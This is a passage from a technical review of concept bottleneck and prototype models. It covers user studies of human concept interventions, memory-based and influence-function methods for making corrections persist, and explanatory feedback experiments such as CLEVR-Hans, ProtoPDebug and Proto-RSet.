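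The studies were also too small to rule out a useful effect. Judging by the researchers' margins of error, the difference of 0.6 percentage points among the specialists is compatible with anything from a true loss of about 9 points to a true gain of about 10. The results for agreement are also less certain than their p-values suggest, because those values match a calculation that treats every image or move as independent, when a handful of people made many of the interventions.

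Furby and colleagues favour another explanation, that people and the model weigh the concepts differently. They repeated the usual intervention test, using the values people had entered instead of dataset labels. The specialists mostly made the concept values more accurate, but the model's diagnoses did not improve overall and got worse as the number of interventions grew.

The blackjack results lend this explanation little support. The accurate model already had 99.8% of its concepts right, so almost any change would introduce a mistake and make its answers worse, however it weighed the concepts. The inaccurate model had mistakes to correct, and interventions maintained or improved its accuracy. The only remaining evidence is the 32 skin images, but a specialist would also make the diagnosis worse if she fixed one of two mistakes that cancel each other out, or left a slider at a value she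 was only trying out. The data fit the first two reasons better than the third, which would need a separate experiment.

### A larger study with simpler controls

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, criticised the blackjack study for its small groups and for putting sliders on concepts that are either true or false. A slider value of 0.6 is hard to interpret for a concept like "the dealer has a ten". Their own two studies had 705 participants in total and let people switch each concept on or off by clicking a box.

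In one study, participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as time pressure or a request to reply. In the other, they distinguished two sparrow species by marks such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items with six concepts, and the researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight. The table shows how often participants were right.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
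|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Suggested answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, all three kinds of help were better than none, but they did not differ significantly from each other. For the sparrows, only the two versions that showed concepts were significantly better than no help. Being able to change the concepts as well as see them added at most one percentage point, similar to what Furby and colleagues had found.

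However, the averages for the whole group include the people who could change concepts but never did, about a third of the total (31 of 87 for the emails, 30 of 86 for the sparrows). Without them, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% among people who saw only the suggested answer. The p-value was 0.049, so the evidence is weak, and people who choose to change concepts may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out those who never changed a concept made no comparable difference for the emails. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since careful people may gain more from a task where they can see the answer by looking closely.

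The participants changed wrong concept values more often than right ones, but left most of the wrong ones as they were. For the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones, compared with 22% and 9% for the emails. They were right on 88% of the sparrow pictures where they changed something and 79% of the others. There was no such gain for the emails, where they were right 82% of the time with changes and 83% without.

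Bogani and colleagues think corrections help when the task is unfamiliar but the concepts are easy to see. Their two tasks differ in both respects, so the results can't show which matters more. The email model was also bad at recognising some of its concepts. In a test on 1,000 emails, it detected only 7% of those that asked the reader to open an attachment.

These studies also asked participants about their trust in the model and found no sign that interventions increase it. Overall trust was about the same in every group with a model. Participants who had changed concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the answer to agree that the system could do better than a human novice. Correcting a model shows people its mistakes, so some loss of confidence may be reasonable.

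### How sure people are about the concepts

Two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts in the study items, using the definitions given to participants. They agreed on 90% of the labels for the sparrows and 74% for the emails. Two people answering yes or no by tossing coins would agree half the time, so 74% is rather low for researchers who knew the definitions well. The sparrow figure is probably inflated, because the researchers had picked photographs in which all six marks were clearly visible.

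Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 crowdworkers to judge 28 features, such as wing colour and beak shape, in each of two bird photographs and to say how unsure they were. A participant could give a beak a 70% chance of being dagger-shaped and a 30% chance of being pointed. This produced 4,984 judgements, about half of them on photographs that the researchers' models had misclassified.

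To see whether people's confidence was justified, the researchers used the expected calibration error. One groups the judgements by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that turned out right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\, \big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of judgements in group $b$ and $n$ is the total number. If someone is 80% sure of each of ten judgements and right on six, the gap for that group is 0.2.

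Most participants did reasonably well, partly because they correctly gave rare features such as purple feathers a probability of zero, but a few did very badly. On average, people set low probabilities too low and high ones too high. Some of this may be because they were saving effort, by rounding up to 100% when nearly certain or ignoring a colour that was merely possible. Participants hardly ever chose "buff", for instance, even for birds that were buff. The standard of comparison was also flawed, because it again came from labels averaged over each species.

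Collins and colleagues then used these judgements as interventions. Some changed a wrong answer to a right one and others changed a right answer to a wrong one, even when the researchers used an idealised rule to choose the concept that should help most. Training the models on uncertain labels helped them handle these interventions, but in simulations too much uncertainty in training made them worse.

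The researchers also had trouble with an older set of labels, whose annotators had recorded whether they were "guessing", "probably" right or "definitely" right. The researchers had to turn "probably" into a number for the model, and their choice sometimes changed its accuracy dramatically. It was also unclear what the annotators were unsure about. Someone who is "probably" right that a beak is dagger-shaped may be certain that it isn't rounded, and spreading the doubt over every possible shape made the corrections much less useful.

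Yes-or-no boxes avoid these problems but force people to guess when a wing is hidden behind a branch. Collins and colleagues argue that forcing people to answer with certainty may be worse than letting them express badly calibrated doubt. A slider labelled "how sure are you?" would at least make clear what 0.7 means, which the sliders in the dermatology study did not.

### Edits that did help

People have had more success with edits that do not require them to judge one picture at a time. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced PCBM, the method of adding a concept layer to an already trained network. For each concept direction $v_j$, the layer measures how far the image's activations $f(x)$ extend along it:

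$$c_j(x) = \frac{f(x) \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}$$

Pruning a concept means setting its weight in the score for one class to zero, which affects every later image.

The researchers built nine tasks in which one class had a spurious feature. In one, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test pictures of keyboards did not. Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten concepts that counted most towards the affected class and chose which to remove. They did not know the spurious feature or the model's accuracy. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per task.

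| Change to the model | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Remove concepts at random | 60.4% |
| Remove the concepts people chose | 71.9% |
| Remove the best concept at each step, using test results | 74.0% |
| Retrain on images like the test images | 82.4% |

Each of the 30 participants improved the model on average across tasks, and eight improved it in every task. Random removal slightly lowered accuracy, so the gains came from the participants' choices of what to remove. Accuracy rose from 52% to 79% for the keyboards but only from 58% to 61% for paintings that had appeared with lamps in training.

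These participants had an easier job than the dermatologists. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had deliberately introduced a fault into every task and told participants to look for concepts that might not hold up in the real world. Recognizing that a cat is not part of a keyboard takes no special training, unlike judging whether a blurred lesion shows scale. Each decision also applied to a whole class, so a few decisions could change many of the model's answers. The participants' experience with machine learning may also have helped, although the task required little knowledge of the model.

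In a recommender system, the person making the correction is often the best authority on the concept, because it describes their own interests. Readers are more likely to be wrong about whether a bird's belly is buff than about whether they want more articles on birds. Furby and colleagues cite LACE, a system by Mysore, Jasim and others (2023) that suggests texts to read based on concepts in a user's profile. When participants edited the concept values, recommendation accuracy rose by 20–47% compared with the initial values. *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (2024) reports that LACE also lets users select or deselect concepts.

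*CLEAR* (2026) presents a recommender whose users can edit a written profile of their interests. Their edits take lasting priority over what the system infers. Randomised tests showed that the system's methods for gathering, placing and ranking items all affected whether an interest that a user had added led to matching recommendations.

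## Making a correction last beyond one prediction

Because an intervention leaves the concept predictor $g$ unchanged, a radiologist may have to correct the same false prediction of a bone spur on one X-ray after another. Researchers have tried to avoid this repetition in three ways. One is to store the correction alongside the network and reuse it on similar inputs. Another is to change the network's weights to roughly what they would be after retraining on corrected data. A third is to edit the concepts in a small model that imitates an ordinary network, then train the ordinary network to imitate the edited model.

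### A memory of past mistakes

*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the concept bottleneck memory model, which leaves $g$ and $f$ unchanged and adds two linked tables, a mistake memory and an intervention memory. When a person corrects a prediction, the mistake memory stores the input's encoding $x_e$ (here, the activations that feed the last layer of $g$), and the intervention memory stores the correction.

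For a new input with encoding $\hat{x}_e$, the model finds the stored mistake at the smallest distance

$$d(\hat{x}_e, x_e) = \lVert \hat{x}_e - x_e \rVert$$

If this distance is below a threshold $t_d$, the model applies the stored correction and $f$ recomputes the answer. Otherwise, it keeps the original prediction. For example, suppose the threshold is 1 and a stored knee has the encoding (2, 1) and the correction "no bone spur". A new knee at (2.3, 1.4) is 0.5 away, so it receives the correction, while a knee at (5, 5) is 5 away and does not.

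A higher threshold reuses each correction more often but with less justification. Steinmann and colleagues look for the highest threshold at which reusing corrections does not lower the accuracy of the final answers. This rule does not measure whether the concepts are correct. If the task is to say whether a digit is odd or even, a correction that turns a 7 into a 9 does not lower accuracy, because both are odd.

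The researchers tested the memory on bird photographs and on digits, where the model predicted the digit as the concept and "odd" or "even" as the answer. For the birds, they filled the memory with corrections to the original test photographs, then tested the model on blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of them. The digit tests were less artificial. In one, the researchers had removed 95% of the nines from the training data, in another, colour was a spurious feature, and in the third, a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers. All the corrections came from dataset labels.

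The table shows how often the final answer was right. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the model, training it further on the data behind the corrections.

| Test | No memory | With memory | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Few nines in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |
| House numbers | 51.0% | 57.3% | – |

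The memory worked well on the images it selected. It reused corrections on about 289 bird photographs per test and raised accuracy on them from 5.0% to 88.7%. But it missed 87% of the model's mistakes on the birds, 64% on the digits with few nines and 73% on the coloured digits. This is partly deliberate, since a strict threshold also protects correct predictions. Only about 1% to 3% of the images the model had already classified correctly received a stored correction.

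Fine-tuning gave much better results on the coloured digits, but it took several passes through the data. After one pass, its accuracy was 70.6%, below the memory's 74.9%. The memory is also easier to maintain, because someone can find and delete the entry for a correction that turns out to be wrong. A fine-tuned network has no separate entry for each correction.

### When similar inputs need different corrections

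The encodings come from the same network that made the mistake. If $g$ confuses an artefact with a bone spur, a knee with a real spur may well have almost the same encoding as the knee whose prediction the radiologist corrected. The memory would then apply the same correction and wrongly mark the real spur as absent.

In the house-number test, about 7,800 images received a reused correction. Accuracy on them rose from 39.9% to 60.8%, but the answer was still wrong for almost four in ten. In the other tests, Steinmann and colleagues found that accuracy on the selected images fell as the memory grew, because more of the encoding space then lay close to some stored mistake. They suggest combining the corrections of several neighbours, which might help when most of them agree.

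A memory also helps little when the mistakes have nothing in common. On ordinary handwritten digits, the model was already right 97.7% of the time, and its few mistakes were isolated, unusual cases. No new image was similar enough to a stored mistake, so the memory had no effect.

### Using the memory to ask for help

The mistake memory can also flag inputs for a person to check. Developers fill it with examples the model is known to get wrong, and the model flags a new input if at least $k$ of them lie within the threshold. Steinmann and colleagues compared this method with flagging the model's least confident answers. They measured how often each method rated a randomly chosen mistake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

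The memory reached 83.4% on the coloured digits, and the confidence rule reached 65.7%. A model that relies on a misleading colour can be confidently wrong, and the memory contained some digits without the misleading colours. The methods were about equal on the ordinary bird photographs (84.8% for the memory and 83.7% for the confidence rule), but the memory did far worse on ordinary digits (64.6% against 93.3%).

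Correcting the bird photographs that the memory flagged achieved 75.5% of the possible improvement in accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the confidence rule. The person does not need to correct every attribute. Correcting about ten of the 28 groups of bird attributes gave 60% of the largest improvement, and correcting more than 19 groups added almost nothing.

### Updating the weights without retraining

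If the training labels contain mistakes, the most direct remedy is to correct them and train the model again. This took about five hours for the knee X-rays in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024). Their method instead estimates the retrained weights from the existing ones. It can correct individual concept labels, remove a concept from the whole model, or delete training examples.

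The method uses influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much a fitted model depends on each data point. Let $\theta$ be the weights of $g$, and let $L(\theta)$ be its total error on the training labels. Training has found the weights $\hat{\theta}$ that minimise this error, so the gradient there, the list of slopes with respect to each weight, is zero:

$$\nabla L(\hat{\theta}) = 0$$

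Now correct some of the labels. Let $S$ be the set of corrected labels, and let $\ell_s(\theta; c_s)$ be the error on label $s$ when its value is $c_s$. With $\tilde{c}_s$ as the corrected value, the new total error is

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \sum_{s \in S} \big[\ell_s(\theta; \tilde{c}_s) - \ell_s(\theta; c_s)\big]$$

The gradient of $L$ is zero at the old weights, so the gradient of the new error there comes only from the corrected labels. This gradient equals $G_{\text{corrected}} - G_{\text{old}}$, where $G_{\text{corrected}}$ is the sum of the gradients of $\ell_s(\hat{\theta}; \tilde{c}_s)$ and $G_{\text{old}}$ is the same sum with the old labels.

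Retraining would look for weights at which the new gradient is zero. Near $\hat{\theta}$, the gradient changes approximately in proportion to the change in the weights:

$$\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta) \approx G_{\text{corrected}} - G_{\text{old}} + H(\theta - \hat{\theta})$$

Here $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $\hat{\theta}$. It describes how quickly each slope changes as each weight changes. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for $\theta$ gives the update:

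$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \hat{\theta} - H^{-1}\big(G_{\text{corrected}} - G_{\text{old}}\big)$$

### A worked example with ten labels

A simple example is a model with one weight $\theta$ that predicts $\theta$ for every example. Let the ten labels be six ones and four zeros, and let the error on label $c_i$ be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - c_i)^2$. The total error is smallest at the mean of the labels, so $\hat{\theta} = 0.6$. The error on one label has gradient $\theta - c_i$ and second derivative 1, so the total error has second derivative $H = 10$.

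Suppose that one of the zeros should have been a one. The gradient with the corrected label is $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$, and with the old label it is $0.6 - 0 = 0.6$. The update is therefore

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 0.6 - \tfrac{1}{10}(-0.4 - 0.6) = 0.7$$

This is the mean of seven ones and three zeros. The formula is exact here because the curvature $H$ depends on neither $\theta$ nor the labels.

Deleting a label gives only an approximate result. For a deletion, the update adds $H^{-1}$ times the deleted label's gradient, so deleting a zero gives $0.6 + 0.06 = 0.66$, while the true mean of the remaining nine labels is about 0.667. The estimate is too low because $H$ is still computed from all ten labels. The error grows with the size of the edit. Deleting all four zeros gives 0.84, but the remaining labels are all ones, so their mean is 1.

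### From one weight to a network

A concept bottleneck model needs two updates because changing $g$ changes the concept values that $f$ receives. Hu and colleagues update $g$ first, then apply the same kind of formula to $f$, comparing $f$'s gradients before and after the concept values change.

Removing a concept raises another problem, because the retrained network would have fewer weights than the old one and the formula cannot compare the two. Hu and colleagues keep the concept's place in the last layer of $g$ but hold its weights at zero, apply the update and then delete the place. Since $f$ is a weighted sum, a concept with the value zero contributes nothing to the answer. They say the method also extends to adding concepts, but work out only removal. Du, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, take a different approach to new concepts and report that their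 model handles them well after one pass of fine-tuning.

The largest practical obstacle is the Hessian $H$, which has 100 trillion entries for a network with ten million weights, too many to compute and invert directly. Hu and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. They also add a small positive number $\delta$ to each diagonal entry, because the Hessian of a deep network may have no usable inverse.

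In the main test of label edits, the researchers changed one concept label on each image in a random 3% of the training set. The table gives the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Method | X-ray F1 | X-ray time | Bird F1 | Bird time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.8825 | 298 min | 0.7971 | 86 min |
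| Influence function without EK-FAC | 0.8639 | 4.6 min | 0.7699 | 1.3 min |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.8808 | 2.4 min | 0.7963 | 0.65 min |

With EK-FAC, the update took less than 1% of the retraining time. (Elsewhere the paper gives 22–30%, which does not fit its measurements.) The results were similar for the other edits. For example, after ten bird concepts were removed, F1 was 0.7787 with the update and 0.7811 with retraining.

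The match with retraining is limited evidence for the method, because changing one of 112 labels on 3% of the bird photographs affects only about 0.03% of all the labels. An unedited model would probably have scored about the same. The test does show that a poor update can do damage, since the version without EK-FAC lost nearly three hundredths of a point on the birds.

Influence functions can also help a person decide which concepts to review. When Hu and colleagues removed the ten bird concepts the method ranked most influential, F1 fell by more than 0.025. Removing the ten least influential changed it by less than 0.005.

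### Repairing a model trained on bad data

In *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) extended the method to adding training examples. They also gave it a harder test, training a model on bird data they had deliberately corrupted and then using the update to undo the damage. When 10% of the training photographs had the wrong species label, the model was about 77.3% accurate. Deleting those photographs with the update raised accuracy to about 79.6%, close to the result of retraining. When they instead flipped 10% of the concept labels, the updated model's F1 score was within 0.003 of the retrained model's.

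They also removed the corrupted data in ten rounds, starting each round from the approximate weights the previous round produced. Errors could have accumulated, but for the deleted photographs the final accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy from retraining. When the edits removed whole concepts, the gap was larger but stayed about the same from round to round.

In both experiments, the researchers knew which data were wrong because they had corrupted them. A hospital would first have to find the bad labels, and the update cannot help if a reviewer overlooks them or changes a correct label to a wrong one.

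Deleting an example should also remove the traces it left in the weights, which matters if a patient withdraws consent. Hu and colleagues tested this with an attack that uses a model's behaviour to infer whether it was trained on a given photograph. Before deletion, the average score was 0.0635 for 200 training photographs and 0.0495 for photographs the model had never seen. After deletion, the training photographs averaged 0.0521, which closes about four fifths of the gap but leaves a detectable difference on average.

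### Where the approximation breaks down

The formula assumes that the slopes change at a constant rate between the old weights and the new ones. This is reasonable for a small edit but less so for a large one, as the deletion of the four zeros showed. In tests on up to 10% of the bird data, Hu and colleagues found that F1 was usually about 0.0025 lower than with retraining, but some removals of up to 20 concepts produced larger gaps.

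The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that retraining would reach the same one. A deep network can have many minima, and a second training run may end in a different one even without any edits. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the formula's error, but the proof assumes that the network's error function is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys, and this is not true of deep networks. The limit is also too loose to guarantee that an edit is better than doing nothing, because it exceeds the largest change the formula could make to the weights. A larger $\delta$ tightens the limit but also makes the edit smaller.

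Hu and colleagues propose adding a new patient's X-ray to the training data after the radiologist corrects it, but a single addition may have too little effect to prevent the next mistake. In the example with ten labels, adding a one moves the mean from 0.6 to about 0.64. One more X-ray among tens of thousands would hardly change the weights, and the network might well predict the same false bone spur on the next knee. A memory can change that next prediction after only one correction. Lin and colleagues tested additions by putting back a tenth of the training set at once, and their overall F1 scores do not show whether a particular mistake recurred.

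### Carrying concept edits into an ordinary network

Both approaches so far start from a concept bottleneck model, which is less accurate than an ordinary network on some tasks. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) aimed to correct an ordinary network directly. Their method, CBM-HNMU, builds a temporary concept model, edits it and trains the original network to reproduce the edited model's output.

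The method starts by finding classes the network often confuses, such as certain pairs of flowers. ChatGPT writes a list of concepts for the dataset, including "oval petals" and "shade of purple". A separate algorithm extracts the visual patterns the network uses in a picture, and CLIP scores how well each pattern matches each concept. The method then fits a weighted sum of these scores to the original network's predictions for the confused classes.

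An algorithm selects which concepts to remove. Using labelled validation images, it adds up how much each concept lowered the right class's score or raised a wrong class's score. It then sets the weights of the worst concepts to zero for the affected class. People labelled the images, but they don't decide which concepts are misleading.

The last step changes the original network's weights. The network learns to match the edited concept model on the confused classes and a frozen copy of itself on all the others. If the frozen copy gives the other classes a total probability of 30%, the edited concept model divides the remaining 70% among the confused classes. After this training, the network can make predictions without the concept model.

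Xiong and colleagues tested the method on six network designs and found an average gain of about one percentage point for each. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, where one network improved from 80.92% to 83.56%. The table compares the method with random concept removal for two of the networks.

| Network and task | Original | Random concepts removed | Selected concepts removed |
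|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50, flowers | 94.28% | 94.72% | 95.36% |
| NFResNet50, birds | 62.41% | 62.51% | 62.67% |
| NFResNet50, aircraft | 64.63% | 64.75% | 64.94% |
| ViT-Small, flowers | 97.24% | 97.81% | 98.20% |
| ViT-Small, birds | 74.75% | 75.23% | 75.39% |
| ViT-Small, aircraft | 69.88% | 69.97% | 70.94% |

Selecting the concepts helped in every row, but removing random concepts still achieved about 40% of the average gain over the original network. By contrast, when Yuksekgonul and colleagues had people choose concepts to prune, random removal slightly lowered accuracy. The gain here may come partly from the extra training, or from knowledge transferred from CLIP through its concept scores. Running the whole procedure without removing any concepts would help separate these effects from the edit.

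The corrected images raise the same doubt. On the flowers, one network correctly classified 51 test images that it had previously got wrong, but only 28 of them involved a class the method had edited. The method worked best when it edited less than a quarter of the classes. Editing all of them made the concept model a poorer imitation and reduced the benefit.

The concept names need checking too. In one example, the original network confused sword lilies with bougainvilleas, and the algorithm removed the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". The importance of the matching visual pattern fell from 0.11 to 0.05, and the network's prediction became correct. But a spadix is the fleshy spike of plants such as arums, and neither of these flowers has one. The network probably relied on something else near the centre of the flower, which CLIP matched to the wrong description.

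Thirty paid volunteers without expert knowledge were involved only after the algorithm had chosen the concepts. They looked at pictures from the confused classes and rated whether each concept pointed to the right class, the wrong class or both. The average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, which Xiong and colleagues interpret as evidence that the concepts mislead people as well as the network. Ratings of randomly chosen concepts would make this easier to judge, since two similar flowers share many features unrelated to the network's mistakes.

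## Correcting the evidence a model relies on: the CLEVR-Hans experiments

A network can recognise grey, cubes and cylinders without error and still classify images by colour when it should use shape. Its concept values are already correct, so the person's feedback has to specify which of them it should use. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) built a dataset called CLEVR-Hans to test whether such feedback works. The name combines CLEVR, an older dataset of computer-generated scenes, with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

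### Scenes with a misleading colour

Each image shows several objects that differ in shape, size, colour, material and position. The smaller version of the dataset, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes.

| Class | Objects that define it | In training images | In test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large cube, large cylinder | The large cube is always grey | The large cube has a random colour |
| 2 | Small metal cube, small sphere | The small sphere is always metal | The small sphere is metal or rubber |
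| 3 | Large blue sphere, small yellow sphere | Nothing misleading | Nothing misleading |

Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. The validation images have the same misleading properties as the training images, so a network that uses grey cubes as a cue does well in validation and badly in the test. The gap between the two scores roughly indicates how much the network relies on the cue. A larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes, four of which have a misleading property.

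### What a heat map leaves out

Stammer and colleagues use ColorMNIST to show the limits of heat maps, also called saliency maps. ColorMNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which every digit has its own colour during training but not in the test. A simple network got 100% of the training digits right but 23% of the test digits.

In one test image, the network mistook a zero for a nine. The zero had the same colour as the nines in the training images. The heat map highlighted the zero, which is where a person would want the network to look. But it couldn't show whether the network had used the colour of those pixels or the shape they formed, since both are in the same place. A person who wants to object to the colour can't mark it separately, because crossing out the digit would also remove the shape.

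The grey cube in CLEVR-Hans poses the same problem, because a person cannot mark its colour in the image without also marking the cube, whereas they can mark a watermark in the corner of a photograph without marking the rest of the picture.

### An explanation in terms of objects

Stammer and colleagues therefore split the model into two modules. The concept module uses a method called Slot Attention to divide the image into slots, ideally one per object, and predicts each object's attributes. Its output is a table $z$ with a row for each object and separate entries for "cube", "large", "grey" and so on. The researchers had trained this module beforehand on CLEVR scenes with labelled objects. (Researchers later tested the Neural Concept Binder on CLEVR-Hans too, and it learns its concepts without such labels.)

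The reasoning module predicts the class from the table. It is a Set Transformer, a network whose output does not depend on the order of the rows.

To explain a prediction, the system starts with the reasoning module and works backwards. A method called integrated gradients gives each entry in the table an importance:

$$e_j = z_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g(\alpha z)}{\partial z_j}\, d\alpha$$

Here $g$ is the reasoning module's output for the class being explained. The integral averages how strongly the output responds to entry $j$ as every entry in the table rises gradually from zero to its actual value. The system keeps only positive importances. It then displays the concept module's attention map for each object with an important entry, which shows where that object is in the image. A user can see that the model relied on the cube in the corner, and that "grey" mattered more than "cube".

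### Turning an objection into a penalty

In explanatory interactive learning, a family of training methods, a model shows its explanations, a person corrects them, and further training penalises explanations that conflict with the corrections. A correction can apply to one image, a whole class or every image. Broader corrections save a lot of work, since one rule such as "never use grey" can cover thousands of images.

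The person can say what the model should use or what it should ignore. For the first kind of feedback, let $A_{id}$ be 1 if entry $d$ in the table for image $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise. With $L_Y$ as the usual error in the answer, the model is trained to minimise

$$L = L_Y + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_d (A_{id} - e_{id})^2$$

For the second kind, $A_{id}$ is 1 for the entries that the model should ignore. The penalty then depends on how much the predicted probabilities $\hat{y}_{ik}$ of the classes $k$ respond to those entries:

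$$L = L_Y + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_d \Big(A_{id}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{id}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{ik}\Big)^2$$

In both formulas, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the feedback.

As a small invented example, suppose every picture contains one object. In training, class 1 consists of grey cubes and class 2 of red spheres. A model computes the score

$$s = 4 \times \text{grey} + 1 \times \text{cube} - 2$$

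and converts it into a probability for class 1 with the function $\sigma$ used earlier for logits. A grey cube scores 3, which gives a probability of 0.95, and a red sphere scores −2, which gives 0.12. If a red cube turns up in the test, it scores −1, and the model wrongly puts it in class 2.

A second model with the score $5 \times \text{cube} - 2$ gives the same scores in training, so both models have the same ordinary loss $L_Y$. They differ in the penalty for using grey. With two classes and a probability $p$ for class 1, the slope inside the brackets is $(1 - 2p)$ times the weight of grey. For a grey cube, the first model's slope is about $-0.905 \times 4 = -3.62$, and its square adds 13.1 to the loss when $\lambda = 1$. The second model gives grey no weight, so its penalty is zero. It also classifies the red cube correctly.

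### Accuracy before and after feedback

All the feedback in these experiments was simulated. For the two-module model, the simulated user knew the true rule for each class and marked the relevant entries for every training image. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary image network and gave it masks showing where the relevant objects were. The table shows test accuracy, while in validation every model scored at least 96%.

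| Model | Feedback | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary network | Object masks | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Two modules | None | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Two modules | Class rules | 91.3% | 95.0% |

Splitting the model into modules helped even without feedback, perhaps because properties such as an object's material are easier to use once they have their own entries. But the model still relied on the misleading cues. The class rules then removed about half of the remaining errors.

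These rules amount to telling the model the answer to the task. A user may only have noticed that grey is suspicious, so the researchers also tried the single rule "never use grey" for all classes. Accuracy on class 1, the class with the grey cube, rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but the average over the three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The other two classes must therefore have dropped from about 96% to 83% on average, possibly because the model no longer required a grey cube for class 1 and began to put other scenes there. Results also varied between the five training runs by more than the overall gain, so it is hard to say that the rule improved the model as a whole.

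### Marking parts to forget or keep

Photographs rarely come with a table of the objects in them. Part-prototype networks compare parts of an image with stored parts of training images, so a person can reject those stored parts instead. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) implemented their earlier proposal to keep a record of rejected concepts so that the network does not learn them again.

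Their method, ProtoPDebug, shows the user the training images on which each prototype is most active. If the prototype has picked up a cue such as a patch of sky, the user marks it, and the system cuts out that part of the image and stores its encoding in a set of forbidden concepts $F_y$ for class $y$. The user can also mark good parts, which go into a set of valid concepts $V_y$. With $v$ classes and prototypes $P_y$ for class $y$, further training adds a forgetting loss and a remembering loss:

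$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_y \max_{p \in P_y,\, f \in F_y} \text{act}(p, f), \qquad \ell_{\text{rem}} = -\frac{1}{v}\sum_y \min_{p \in P_y,\, q \in V_y} \text{act}(p, q)$$

The activation $\text{act}$ is high when two encodings are close. The first loss pushes prototypes away from the forbidden part they most resemble, and the second pulls them towards the valid part they least resemble.

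The researchers first added coloured squares to the training pictures of three out of five bird species. Marking one example of each square was enough for ProtoPDebug to match a network trained on clean pictures. A rival method that penalises activity on irrelevant pixels did not match it, even with a mask for every training image. ProtoPDebug applies each marked example to every picture where that square appears, whereas a mask for one photograph is of little use for others.

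A harder test was to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where the cues included marks left by the imaging process. Over several rounds of feedback, the F1 score on X-rays from other sources rose from 0.26 to 0.54. These main experiments had no recruited participants.

In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) added coloured squares to the training pictures of 100 bird species. They then asked 31 people, recruited through the website Prolific, to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The participants removed about 81 prototypes each and took 34 minutes on average.

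Their system, Proto-RSet, leaves the prototypes and the layers below them unchanged and looks for other weights $w$ in the last layer that work almost as well. Near the best weights $w^*$, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(w) \approx \ell(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^T H (w - w^*)$$

where $H$ is again the Hessian. All the weights that keep this loss below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid. To remove prototype $j$, the system looks for a point in the ellipsoid where $w_j$ is exactly zero. If there is none, it tells the user that the model cannot do without that prototype.

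The computation took 2.1 minutes per participant, compared with 94 minutes for ProtoPDebug on the same choices. The study shows that lay people can remove a cue quickly and with little computation, but not that the model's predictions improved, since validation accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

The warning proved useful on a skin-lesion model. The researchers removed nine of its 21 prototypes, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The system blocked the removal of a tenth prototype that also looked wrong. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy dropped to 57.9%.

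### Asking what a prototype stands for

A prototype can also represent a property such as "blue" or "pentagon" instead of part of an image. In *Interactive Disentanglement*, Stammer, Memmel and colleagues (2021) developed interactive Concept Swapping Networks, which have a separate set of prototype slots for each category, such as colour, shape and size.

The network learns from pairs of images that share a known category. If two objects are both blue, it swaps their colour codes and redraws both images. This works only if the colour code contains what the objects have in common, so each slot gradually comes to represent one colour. After training, the network can draw the typical object for a slot, or show a group of images that use the same slot so that a person can check whether they belong together.

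On simple pictures of coloured shapes, two of the networks had put pentagons and circles in the same slot. The researchers simulated a user who moved all the pentagons to an empty slot. In all the networks, the simulated user also banned slots that duplicated others. Afterwards, a simple classifier identified the objects' colour, shape and size from the codes with 100% accuracy.

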